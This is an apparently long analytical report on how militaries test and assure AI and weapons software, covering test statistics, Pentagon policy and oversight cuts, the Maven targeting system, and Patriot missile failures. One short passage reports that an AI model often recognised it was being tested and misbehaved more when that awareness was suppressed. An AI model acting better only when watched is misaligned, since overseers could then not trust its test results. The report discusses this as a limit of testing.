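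Software must also pass separate security checks to get an "authority to operate" before it can run on a military network. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, estimates that this takes three to six months or longer, while an essay in War on the Rocks puts it at 12 to 18 months. Courtney warns that neither the manual nor the 2026 defence authorisation act makes adversarial attacks a formal stage of testing the model. The drone's neural network could therefore pass every required test and still fail against an enemy who paints a misleading pattern on a tank.

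The results go into an assurance case, a written argument that links evidence to claims. For the drone, the main claim might be that it is trustworthy enough for daytime reconnaissance over farmland. Supporting claims would be that the network finds enough tanks, that crews notice its mistakes and that an intruder can't alter its pictures. Each claim needs evidence and a list of assumptions. If the army later wants to fly the drone over a city, the document should show which evidence no longer applies.

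Britain has relied on safety arguments for longer. Its Defence Standard 00-56 requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations.

Such an argument can fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A written argument is useful only if someone independent has the time and skill to challenge it.

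### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It does not ban autonomous weapons, but they must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*). They must also go through rigorous verification and realistic developmental and operational tests.

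According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive's 2012 text listed enemy jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. The directive also calls for weapons to work as expected against adversaries who adapt, and for new tests when a weapon changes after its first operational evaluation. But it sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials.

According to the White House text, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published an update by early December.

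The debate about the update is partly about what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes that the Pentagon treat the whole kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited update. The choice matters for testing because software that recommends targets but doesn't fire may fall outside the current directive, even when crews act on most of its recommendations.

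### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a system completes every trial without a failure, testers can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would make such a result less than 5 per cent likely. After 300 trials without a failure, they can rule out failure rates above 0.99 per cent. The limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. If the system fails once, testers need over 50 per cent more trials in total to support the same claim.

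| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

At 100 realistic trials a day, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take more than eight years.

A strict test can also reject a good system. If the requirement is a failure rate below 1 per cent, a system with a true rate of 0.5 per cent meets it, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 2,850. Testers can reduce this risk by running more trials and allowing a few failures, but that takes longer.

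The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but test flights rarely are. If the 300 trials were 30 passes over the same tanks on each of ten flights, the passes on one flight would share the weather, the crew and much of the scenery. If all the passes on each flight succeeded or failed together, the testers would have only ten independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

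The estimate from 300 trials without a failure also depends on test conditions resembling wartime conditions. If 10 per cent of wartime missions take place in untested conditions, the trials provide no evidence about those missions. In the worst case, all of those missions fail, and the overall failure rate could be nearly 11 per cent.

An update creates another gap, because the record belongs to the old version. Testers don't always have to start again. They can run both versions on fresh inputs and count the disagreements, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. Since the new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree,

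new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + disagreement rate.

If the versions agree on all 3,000 inputs tested, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the versions disagree on fewer than 0.1 per cent of such inputs. They can then be at least 90 per cent confident that the new version's failure rate is below about 1.1 per cent. The confidence is lower for this combined figure because either of the two limits might be wrong.

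Replacing a model is harder to test than making a small correction, because a new commercial language model will word thousands of answers differently from its predecessor, and someone has to decide which differences matter. If the Pentagon replaced a model every 30 days and wanted to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 each time, it would need about 100 trials a day. For 1 in 100,000, it would need about 10,000 a day. Only a simulator could run that many, and the result would depend on how well the simulator represents war.

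A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them could pass any number of trials and still fail often in use. CNAS reports that on some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 per cent for the previous version. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

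These limits strengthen the case for proofs where engineers can write the specification, since a proof about a flight monitor can replace hundreds of thousands of flights. To evaluate target recognition, armed forces still depend on test scores.

### Maven's 60 per cent

The best-known public test score for a US military AI system is for Maven, which helps analysts find targets in images and other data. War on the Rocks reports that as of 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. It attributes both figures to the same evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

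The test measured only object identification, not how well Maven ranks targets or what happens when an analyst corrects its output. It predates Maven's use in the 2026 war against Iran, when the platform also included Claude. The essay doesn't give the types of sensor, the weather or the number of objects. If the corps tested 100 objects with each method, the margin of error on the 24-point difference would be about 12 points either way. With only 20 objects each, it would be about 27 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

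The accuracy figures also don't separate missed targets from false ones, such as a farm truck labelled as a tank.

Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily make Maven less useful than a person. Suppose that in an hour an analyst examines 50 objects and Maven examines 1,000. At the published rates, the analyst identifies 42 correctly and makes eight mistakes, while Maven identifies 600 correctly and makes 400 mistakes. Maven's speed could be valuable if analysts check everything it flags, but if they are too busy, its mistakes go uncorrected. The published scores measure analysts and Maven working separately, so they don't show whether analysts check Maven's results in practice.

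A War on the Rocks essay argues that the Pentagon has no independent way to tell whether the gap has closed and that it relies on benchmarks from its vendors. Maven may well have improved since 2024, given how quickly AI has advanced, but outsiders have no newer figures to confirm it.

### Cuts to the test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major US weapons and reports on the results. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts in the Director's office. Before the order, the office had 94 staff, 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, and ended its contractor support within a week.

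The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gives Hegseth's reasons. An internal review had found that the office did redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the deployment of the best systems. The memorandum estimates that the reorganization will save more than $300 million a year and says the office will still perform its core legal duties.

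The office then dropped 94 of the 251 programmes it oversaw, including several space and missile defence efforts, according to *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. A letter from Warren's office adds that the dropped programmes included the Army's planned long-range assault aircraft, one of the service's highest priorities.

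The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. The office's staff told GAO that each of them now had more programmes to follow. As a rough measure, the office had 2.7 programmes per person when it had 251 programmes and 94 people, and would have 3.8 with 45 people and the shorter list of 173.

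A letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) quotes the audit as warning of a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". A warning about risk is weaker evidence than a count of faulty weapons would be. According to the audit, several factors contributed to the shorter list, and the testing office has restructured how it works.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the Pentagon's testing office had a reputation in Congress as an "honest broker". The armed services want their programmes to succeed, so Congress benefits from a second opinion. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the money wasted on faulty weapons will far exceed the savings from cutting the office.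 This may be right, because faults are usually cheaper to fix before a force buys hundreds of copies of a weapon, but nobody can yet compare the two sums.

The cuts affect AI less directly than aircraft and missiles, since the office follows individual weapon programmes. According to War on the Rocks, the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The Pentagon's responsible AI division could also do this work, but it is short of people too. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO report from October, which found that only three of the division's ten authorised posts were filled as of February.

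GAO surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 responsible AI guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to generalize to the rest. But a 30-day update cycle makes monitoring more important, because much of the evidence about each new version will come from its use.

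### Waivers against statutory duties

Getting an authority to operate can take far longer than the 30 days that the January 2026 strategy allows for fielding a new commercial model. The strategy relies on its Barrier Removal Board to resolve such delays, but the board can waive only requirements that aren't set by statute.

Hegseth defended the change in a January speech, calling it "unacceptable" that the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles took months and years. Some of the delay seems hard to justify. Courtney gives the example of an AI that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Air Force certifies it and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers don't have to look at the Air Force's evidence. They would start again, although much of what the Air Force learned would probably be relevant.

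Courtney considers the board a poor remedy for that problem because it deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise, while a standing agreement to accept another service's evidence would prevent them. Critics also object to waivers in principle. The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that the board makes oversight a negotiable exception rather than a baseline, just as the Pentagon is losing the staff who could judge which waivers are safe.

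Congress has put some duties beyond the board's reach. The 2026 defence authorisation act, signed on 18 December 2025, made several demands, which Courtney sets out:

- Section 1512 requires a policy within 180 days on AI security and governance, covering threats such as tampering with models and hostile prompts.
- Section 1513 requires a security framework that builds on the existing rules for defence contractors.
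- Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models, with a framework due by June 2027 that includes performance standards and testing procedures.
- Section 1534 requires sandboxes, which are closed environments where people can try out AI safely.

The assessment framework arrives about 17 months after the January strategy. Courtney thinks this is too late for the strategy's main projects. By then the armed forces could have replaced their commercial models several times. The June 2026 memorandum ordered standard testing methods sooner, by early October, and called for an AI test range if Congress funds it. War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum didn't name an office to lead assurance or fund the work.

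Some recent Pentagon rules favour speed over checking, but others require checks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified since September. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security.

Courtney proposes matching the amount of testing to the stakes. Chatbots and other office tools would go through automated checks within 72 hours. A system that supports operations, such as one for planning supplies, would get a 15-day review in which reviewers accept another service's results. Only targeting, autonomous weapons and other safety-critical systems would need a full assurance case. This would free testers to work on the systems where rare failures would do the most harm. The proposal has no cost estimate, and its categories could be hard to apply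 to a general-purpose model, since the same chatbot can summarise both a travel policy and a list of targets. The former intelligence official who wrote in The Cipher Brief would handle this by approving a model only for particular uses, not for government work in general.

### Does testing speed adoption?

War on the Rocks claims that better testing would speed up adoption, because commanders field only systems that have passed a test they trust, and operators bypass systems they don't trust. A test can speed up adoption only if it persuades someone who would otherwise have refused to field or use the system. If the commander would have fielded the system anyway, waiting for it to pass a test only delays its use.

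Two cases fit the claim, because strong evidence came before wider use. The F-16's ground-collision system had a record of saving pilots before the Air Force extended it to the F-35. DARPA's verified helicopter software had survived its attack trials by 2017, and in 2025 the Air Force agreed to use tools from that line of work on the Reaper drone. But the evidence for the collision system came mostly from service, and the Reaper agreement came at least eight years after the helicopter trials, so convincing evidence did not make adoption quick.

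The essay itself contains a counterexample in Maven, which the Pentagon adopted widely without the kind of public, independent test the essay calls for. Analysts outscored Maven by 24 points in 2024, and no newer independent results are public, yet US Central Command relied on it heavily in 2026. Commanders may have had private evidence, or may have valued its speed enough to accept the errors.

Commanders may also ignore a bad test result, as they did with an older drone, the Predator. In October 2001, the Pentagon's operational test office reported that the Predator was neither operationally effective nor suitable. Its faults included trouble in bad weather. The Air Force kept using it and bought many more, because commanders valued a camera that could stay over one place for most of a day. The testers were right that the drone fell short of its requirements, but those requirements did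 not measure its value in the war that followed.

The clearest cases of testing that only causes delay are tests that repeat earlier work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on defences against drones that Hegseth signed in September 2026. Under the memorandum, the services may no longer repeat a safety review for the same equipment and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must accept test results from other parts of the government and can grant interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment.

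That last rule is sensible where troops are already under attack. If a base faces ten drone attacks a month and a new jammer would stop half of them, six more months of testing would let through 30 attacks that the jammer could have stopped. The tests are worth the wait only if they are likely to prevent something worse, such as the jammer blocking the base's own air defence radar. For a system that no one needs until a war begins, the same delay does much less harm.

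The memorandum reduces testing but also depends on it. An official can reuse a result or grant interim approval only if someone has done a good test and recorded what it covered. This is the most convincing version of the claim that testing speeds adoption, but because the memorandum is so recent, it is not yet clear whether approvals have become faster.

### Requirements and opponents

Even a thorough operational test usually measures whether a system meets its requirements. If the requirement is that a drone finds 90 per cent of tanks in daylight, a drone that does so passes whether the enemy's drones find 50 per cent or 99 per cent. Military advantage depends on that comparison and on how the enemy responds, for example by buying cheap decoys. The requirement may have been written before anyone considered decoys.

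Testers sometimes use soldiers as a mock enemy. But these exercises are expensive, and a handful can't provide hundreds of independent trials. The mock enemy also has to follow safety rules and may have only days to learn a system's weaknesses, while a real enemy could have months.

The Pentagon's newest plan for autonomous weapons gives more weight to performance in contests. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created in September 2026, is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its leaders promise that the Pentagon will choose which systems to buy in quantity based on results in competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This could reveal weaknesses that testing against a fixed requirement would miss, especially if the opposing team can change its tactics between rounds.

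A Senate bill would give a similar command authority to run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would know its weapons well and could test them quickly, but it would also be judging systems that its budget and reputation depend on. An outside team could reduce that conflict of interest by choosing the opposing tactics and publishing its scoring rules before each contest.

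## Evidence from wars and accidents

Combat records involve a real enemy, which exercises and competitions can only imitate. After an accident, an inquiry can sometimes trace the failure to a line of code or a misunderstood order. The best-documented cases concern the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system with an automatic mode in which it fires unless a person stops it. The Patriot ran on ordinary software rather than a neural network, so investigators could read the program.

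### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the air base there never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then examines only a small region, called the range gate, around that point. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and the battery can fire. If the prediction is wrong, the radar searches the wrong region and doesn't find the Scud.

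The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer had room for only 24 of them. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too small by a fraction ε = 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the computed time was therefore short by

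360,000/2²⁰ = 0.3433 seconds.

This error alone should have been harmless, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the pulses arrive at *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the program converts both times in the same way, the computed interval is

(1 − ε)*t*₂ − (1 − ε)*t*₁ = (1 − ε)(*t*₂ − *t*₁).

For pulses one second apart, that is wrong by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres. Skeel found that an improvement had stopped the errors from cancelling. While adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had written a more accurate conversion, but they had not inserted it in all of the half-dozen places that needed it. The program then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one:

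*t*₂ − (1 − ε)*t*₁ = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + ε*t*₁.

The extra term, ε*t*₁, grows for as long as the computer stays on. GAO estimated the effect on the range gate.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half its width, which was enough for the system to lose its target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances are less certain than the times, because they imply a Scud speed of 2,000 metres per second, while GAO elsewhere gives about 1,680. At the lower speed, the final shift would be about 575 metres, still far more than half the gate's width.

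On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, but officials did not use the data to work out when the system would fail. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number, because they assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. Switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

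### Which test or proof would have caught it

An endurance test like the one the Army ran after the war would have revealed the fault. Testers could also have found it faster by starting a simulator's clock at 100 hours. They had little reason to try either, because the Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place.

A proof could have caught the error too, but only with the right specification. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* lists an upper limit on rounding error among the possible goals of program verification. The Patriot's engineers might have tried to prove that the error in elapsed time stays below 0.0687 seconds for every running time up to *T*. The proof would succeed if *T* were eight hours and fail if it were 100 hours. Engineers who shared the Army's assumption would have chosen a small *T* and obtained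 a valid proof for the software that failed at Dhahran.

Marché and Ayad make a similar assumption in *Drift of a clock using floating-point numbers*, which gives a machine-checked proof about a simplified clock program. They limit the running time to a little over a day, noting that the real battery was not supposed to run for four days. They prove that the clock drifts by no more than 4,000 seconds in that time. They acknowledge that the real error is much smaller, but a Patriot would need a proven bound more than 50,000 times tighter.

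A better specification would have required every part of the program to convert the same clock reading to the same number. This requirement doesn't depend on running time, so the half-finished update would have violated it no matter how long the designers assumed a battery would run.

Cuoq (2012), in *About the rounding error in these Patriot missiles*, objects to researchers who use the Patriot case to advertise their tools. He asks whether those tools can handle the Patriot's unusual 24-bit and 48-bit arithmetic, and whether they would detect that two routes through the program give different results. He adds that the first Ariane 5 rocket failed after its engineers, short of time and money, skipped ordinary tests on the faulty component, and that they would probably have skipped a proof too unless it was cheaper and quicker than doing no test.

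Even with a perfect clock, the battery might not have stopped the Scud. According to a course page from the University of Notre Dame, the Army claimed during the war that Patriots intercepted 80 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia, and reduced the figure to 70 per cent soon afterwards. Later testimony to Congress suggested that the true rate could be below 10 per cent, or even zero.

The failure at Dhahran is some evidence for both sides of the argument about speed. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and an incomplete modification turned a harmless rounding error into a fatal one. But if the correction had arrived two days sooner, the battery could have tracked the Scud.

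The case also shows why it helps to be able to read a program. Programmers released a correction within five days of receiving the Israeli data, and GAO's investigators confirmed the cause by examining individual machine instructions. CNAS credits such incidents with driving decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for ordinary software. If a neural network had done the tracking, engineers might have retrained it until the symptom disappeared without knowing whether they had removed the cause.

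### Allied aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Defense Science Board (2005), a report summary from a panel that advises the Pentagon, credits Patriot batteries with eight successes and one probable success against nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired.

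The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The rules of engagement did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The Army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked one set of codes for identifying friendly aircraft, and the Tornado's system for replying to identification signals had probably lost power without warning the aircrew.

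Proving that the code matched its specification would not have saved the Tornado, because the software classified the aircraft as the written criteria required. Testing those criteria on recorded flights of allied aircraft returning to base would have been more useful. The inquiry wanted narrower criteria based on Iraq's known weapons, but these might have missed a weapon nobody knew Iraq had.

*Patriot Wars* (2017), by Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the 1970s, describes the loss of the F/A-18. After the Tornado's loss, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

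The precaution had created an order whose effect the officer didn't know or had forgotten. A clear warning on the display that readying the launchers would fire a missile might have prevented the shooting, without anyone needing to understand how the computer classified its targets. A proof might have helped only if someone had specified that a launcher must never fire without a separate order, and automatic mode was designed to fire without one.

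Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the time that Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose a computer recognises every missile but also mistakes one friendly sortie in 5,000 for a missile. About eight of its 17 alarms would be for friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board thought largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, and recommended giving operators more control.

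Operators also need the skills to use that control. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened crews' ability to keep track of aircraft. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. Earlier studies had found its decision rules too brittle for ordinary air defence, and the first guidance had told crews not to use it. Hawley is the source for his own warnings, but the Defense Science Board also criticised training crews to trust the software. If his account is right, the Army already had evidence of the danger and failed to act on it, so another test report might not have changed much.

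### Targeting in the war against Iran

The 2026 US campaign against Iran involved newer AI and far more targets. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven targeting platform to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It says the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

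The main official account comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". His office runs both systems, and he was asking Congress to support their expansion.

Stanley claims that the systems cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and elsewhere that they cut the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. He may mean separate steps. If a computer proposes a target in 20 seconds and staff then take four hours to coordinate the strike, the process takes about four hours, and another minute spent checking the target would lengthen it by less than 0.5 per cent.

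Checking strikes also takes staff time. Thirteen thousand strikes in 38 days average about 340 a day. One-minute checks would take less than six hours of work a day in total, and hour-long checks would need about 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts. That seems manageable for a large campaign, but checking becomes much harder at the speeds officials want. War on the Rocks reports a claim from Project Maven of 5,000 targets in one day, for which hour-long checks would need 625 analysts. It also cites a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If 50 people shared that work equally, each would have three minutes per decision.

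Five thousand targets a day is also about 15 times the average number of daily strikes. If the claim is accurate, finding targets probably didn't limit the campaign on most days, and the supply of aircraft and weapons may have mattered more. Faster targeting could still help against something that moves, such as a missile launcher that will leave within the hour, but against a fixed building it may only make the same strike happen sooner.

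The number of strikes doesn't measure what they achieved. Stanley mentions that early in the campaign, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. So the rapid opening did not prevent retaliation, although Iran might have retaliated more heavily after a slower one.

Stanley's statement includes nothing about mistaken strikes, investigations or how often officers rejected a target the AI had proposed. The published totals are as consistent with an error rate of 1 per cent, which would mean 130 strikes on the wrong target, as with 5 per cent, which would mean 650. When a strike goes wrong, outsiders usually can't tell whether the model misread a picture, a database listed a building's former use, or an officer chose the target without the AI. To find out, investigators would need Maven's logs, the intelligence available at the time and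 a record of who approved the strike.

It is also unclear how much of the tempo came from AI. Stanley argues that even the best image-recognition models are useless to analysts who must work with slides and eight disconnected screens. He calls designing the technology around how people make decisions "the real breakthrough". Putting the same data on one screen without a neural network might have saved much of the time. The comparison with 2003 also reflects more than two decades of change in sensors, weapons and planning. Nobody ran the campaign with a more interpretable or better-verified Maven, so we can't tell from it whether assurance would have helped.

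### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine may be the strongest case for speed, because each side can quickly see whether its latest drones work and change them if they don't. Stanley presents Ukraine as a model for the Pentagon. He says it now produces millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each, and contrasts them with missiles that cost millions of dollars and are used to shoot down $20,000 drones. But he considers cost less important than Ukraine's ability to identify a problem on the battlefield and deploy a solution quickly.

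These are round numbers from an official making a case for investment. They measure production and price, not hits, and Stanley doesn't say how many of the drones use AI. AI guidance could help against jamming, which can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. If onboard software recognises the target and steers for the last few hundred metres, the drone doesn't need the link for that stretch.

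A simple model shows why frequent updates could matter more than careful ones. Suppose that a drone normally hits its target 50 per cent of the time, that a new form of jamming cuts this to 10 per cent, and that the enemy introduces a new form every eight weeks. A force that adapts in one week averages

(1 × 10 + 7 × 50)/8 = 45 per cent.

A force that spends six weeks verifying each update has an average hit rate of only 20 per cent. To match the faster force, its verified drones would need an impossible hit rate of 150 per cent in the remaining two weeks. If the real numbers are close to these, greater accuracy alone can't make up for the delay of repeating verification with every update. A geofence that stays in place while the guidance software changes could still be worth having.

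Cheap attack drones are also well suited to learning through use. A miss costs perhaps $1,000, and the drone's operators can often see it on video and report it that day. A Patriot may mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile only once or twice in a war, killing the aircraft's crew. Stanley's recommendation to iterate quickly is therefore much more convincing for the drone than for the Patriot.

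A published hit rate for AI-guided drones could mislead, because it depends on which launches it includes and which missions the drones fly. Suppose that a unit launches 100 drones, 40 reach the target area and 28 hit. A manufacturer could report a hit rate of 70 per cent by counting only the drones that reached the target area, while the unit's commander would count all 100 and get 28 per cent. Crews may also save AI-guided drones for heavily jammed areas, which would make the technology look worse than it is, or use them only in clear weather, which would make it look better. A fair comparison would assign guided and unguided drones at random to similar missions and count every launch.

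Fast updates can help with less dangerous software too. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) studies Kessel Run, an Air Force software group whose programs supported the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Ding argues that the group reduced the risk of accidents by revising its software repeatedly, because programmers learned of operators' problems while they could still change the design. A full specification written years in advance can miss those problems.

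### Did soldiers stop using systems they distrusted?

The Patriot cases provide only partial support for the adoption argument's prediction that operators will avoid unreliable systems.

The clearest example of avoidance is US commanders' decision in 1991 not to use portable data recorders that could have measured the Patriot's performance. They believed the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and their data revealed the timing error. A force that distrusts a device can therefore lose the evidence it needs to judge the rest of the system. Showing that the recorders could not interrupt the Patriot might have changed the US commanders' minds.

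The Army kept using the Patriot after both wars. According to Hawley, self-congratulation after 1991 led it to rely too much on automatic mode. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries put their launchers on standby but kept automatic mode on. They needed the Patriot against ballistic missiles, and Hawley explains that those engagements are too fast and complex for people to control directly.

Stanley reports a four-fold increase in Maven users during the Iran campaign and more than 50,000 users in all. These figures don't show how many people relied on the AI's recommendations, since Maven also provides maps, data and shared displays. Still, these cases and the Predator's purchase despite its bad test report suggest that forces tend to keep a flawed system when they need it urgently and have no good substitute. If they distrust it, they may restrict what it does rather than drop it.

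The record may underrepresent systems that troops abandoned. An unused system causes no accidents and prompts no inquiries, so researchers are less likely to hear about it.

### Why case histories cannot settle the question

The Dhahran failure shows that a tiny arithmetic error can defeat a weapon in combat, and the Tornado shootdown shows that software can cause a disaster while following its written criteria. Neither case shows how often such things happen, or whether money spent on verification would have helped more than the same money spent on training or radios.

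Ding studies three accidents in which programmers had weak ties to operators and one success in which the ties were close. To estimate how much close ties help, researchers would also need to study accidents that happened despite close ties and projects that worked well despite weak ones. If 100 projects had weak ties and 97 of them never had an accident, the three failures would be much weaker evidence that close ties prevent accidents.

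Successful verification is especially hard to find in the historical record. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) points out that when engineers find and correct a bug, the failure never happens, so there is hardly anything to measure. If someone had corrected the Patriot's clock in 1990, no one would now cite the fix as a success for verification. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system is an exception because its saves are easy to recognise.

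Most accidents also have several causes. If all eight factors in the Tornado inquiry were necessary, removing any one would have saved the aircraft. Experts on software, training and radios could then each claim, with equal reason, that their remedy would have worked. The inquiries differed in emphasis. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the failure of the Tornado's reply system and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and he named the Patriot's criteria and rules of engagement among the factors.

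Researchers have drawn different lessons from the *Vincennes* shooting of 1988. Kahn and colleagues use it as a warning about people who ignore a correct machine, which suggests training people to trust good software. Ding traces it to decisions made in designing the ship's software and to the distance between the developers and the crew, which suggests building software that people can use under stress. Both explanations may be partly right.

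Secrecy makes these disagreements harder to resolve. The Pentagon classified the Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot. Access to secret material doesn't always settle the question, though, because the board found that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes. Wartime claims also tend to come from people with a reason to report success. Estimates of the Patriot's interception rate fell after the first reports, which is a reason to be cautious about the first figures from Iran or Ukraine.

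Armed forces could get better evidence by recording more and by planning how they introduce updates. The Patriot correction could not reach every battery on the same day in 1991. When a force has to stagger deliveries, it could draw lots to decide which equally exposed units get the update first, then compare their results with those of the units still waiting. This would work for frequent events such as drone hits, but not for friendly fire by Patriots. There were only two such shootings in 41,000 sorties, so even a change that prevented half of them would be impossible to detect in a war of that size.

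## Models of arms races and of how long a lead lasts

Researchers use race models to study how carefully rivals prepare for the next war, because combat records only show how weapons performed in a past one. In these models, competitors decide how much safety to give up to get ahead. In some models safety only slows a competitor down, while in others better safety methods also let it do more.

### A race in which safety costs speed

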